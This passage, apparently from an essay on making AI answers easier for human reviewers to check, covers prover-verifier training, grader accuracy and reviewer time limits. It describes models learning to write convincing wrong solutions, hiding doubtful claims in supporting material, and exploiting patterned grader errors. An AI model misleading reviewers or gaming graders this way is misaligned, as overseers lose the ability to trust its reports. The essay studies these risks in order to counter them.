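The clearer solutions could contain more statements. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The original model wrote two short calculations. After five rounds, the model also restated each fact before using it. A limit on the number of claims would penalise this, even if the extra statements made the solution quicker to check.

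Training for clarity raised accuracy less than training only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

That paper tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions so that the verifier can check them, without changing the answers. In a test with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds of training, but nobody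 tested whether people found them easier to check.

The evidence that this training helps people comes from one set of school mathematics problems. The method also needs known answers, which are scarce for the questions reviewers most need help with. A weak model may be a poor stand-in for a person checking facts, because neither can tell whether a date is right without looking it up. For factual answers, the verifier would probably need the same sources as the reviewer.

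As a side effect, the training teaches the model to write convincing wrong solutions, because a single model plays both roles. In a small trial, people became worse at spotting these solutions over successive rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the trial had design flaws.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem without such training. When Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, the most accurate ones tended to rank among the lowest for error verifiability, mainly because their explanations made wrong answers harder to catch.

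### How accurate must the checker be?

All these rewards depend on an automated checker that makes mistakes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues tested how much those mistakes matter. They trained small Qwen models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of AI graders that marked answers against checklists. Three leading models then scored the results.

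Cheap graders often worked nearly as well as expensive ones. Marking answers to 1,000 medical questions cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with the open model Gemma 4 26B. Across the three subjects, models trained with Gemma scored on average one percentage point below those trained with the best grader in each test. An even cheaper choice of grader lowered scores by 2.7 points on average and by 6.2 points on one set of medical questions. The researchers did not train any model with Opus as the grader, so they don't know how much its extra accuracy would have helped.

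Training with very weak graders made models worse. One such grader left the smallest model well below its score before training. An 8-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers also ended up worse than it started, although its grades agreed with those of the three leading models about as often as Gemma's did on the hard medical questions. Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show whether a grader will stay reliable as the model in training changes.

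These results suggest that a rough estimate of checking time might be good enough for training. Random errors in the estimate are probably safer than errors that follow a pattern. For example, if the estimate is too low for every broad claim, training will favour broad claims.

### Reviewers with different amounts of time

A limit that suits one reviewer may not suit another. A water engineer might check all 24 claims in half an hour and want every one, while the official has time for only seven. A model with a fixed limit of seven claims would withhold useful information from the engineer.

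A developer could instead state the reviewer's time and background in each training request, and set *T* and the checking times to match. The model would then practise writing reports for reviewers such as an official with 30 minutes or an engineer with three hours. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of stand-in reviewer would matter. Training became unstable when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and the solutions were accurate but hard to follow when the two were the same size. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size worked better.

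Users seldom say how much time they have, so the model would need a default. It could give a short answer first and provide the supporting evidence on request. The official might get five claims, spend 20 minutes checking them, and use the remaining ten minutes to check two of the measurements behind the claim about lead. The engineer could ask for all the evidence.

This arrangement creates another way to hide claims. A model could move a doubtful measurement into the supporting material, where the official might never look, and keep the conclusion that depends on it. The penalty should count every claim the conclusion depends on, including those outside the short answer. During training, graders could also check the supporting material for a random sample of answers, so that moving a claim there wouldn't reliably hide it.

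### What developers' written rules ask for

AI companies train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for answers that are thorough but efficient. They state that users benefit from detail and that redundant text wastes their time. They also call for the model to express uncertainty when the uncertainty should affect what the user does.

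Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, discourages unnecessary warnings and caveats. It also says that Claude may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight because it works so quickly. When Claude helps develop other AI models, the constitution says it should give heavy weight to keeping its work legible to people.

Neither document sets a limit based on how long a reviewer needs to check an answer. A grader applying their rules could mark down an answer for padding, but would have no instruction to prefer an answer with seven claims to one with 24 when all the claims are relevant and the reviewer has half an hour.
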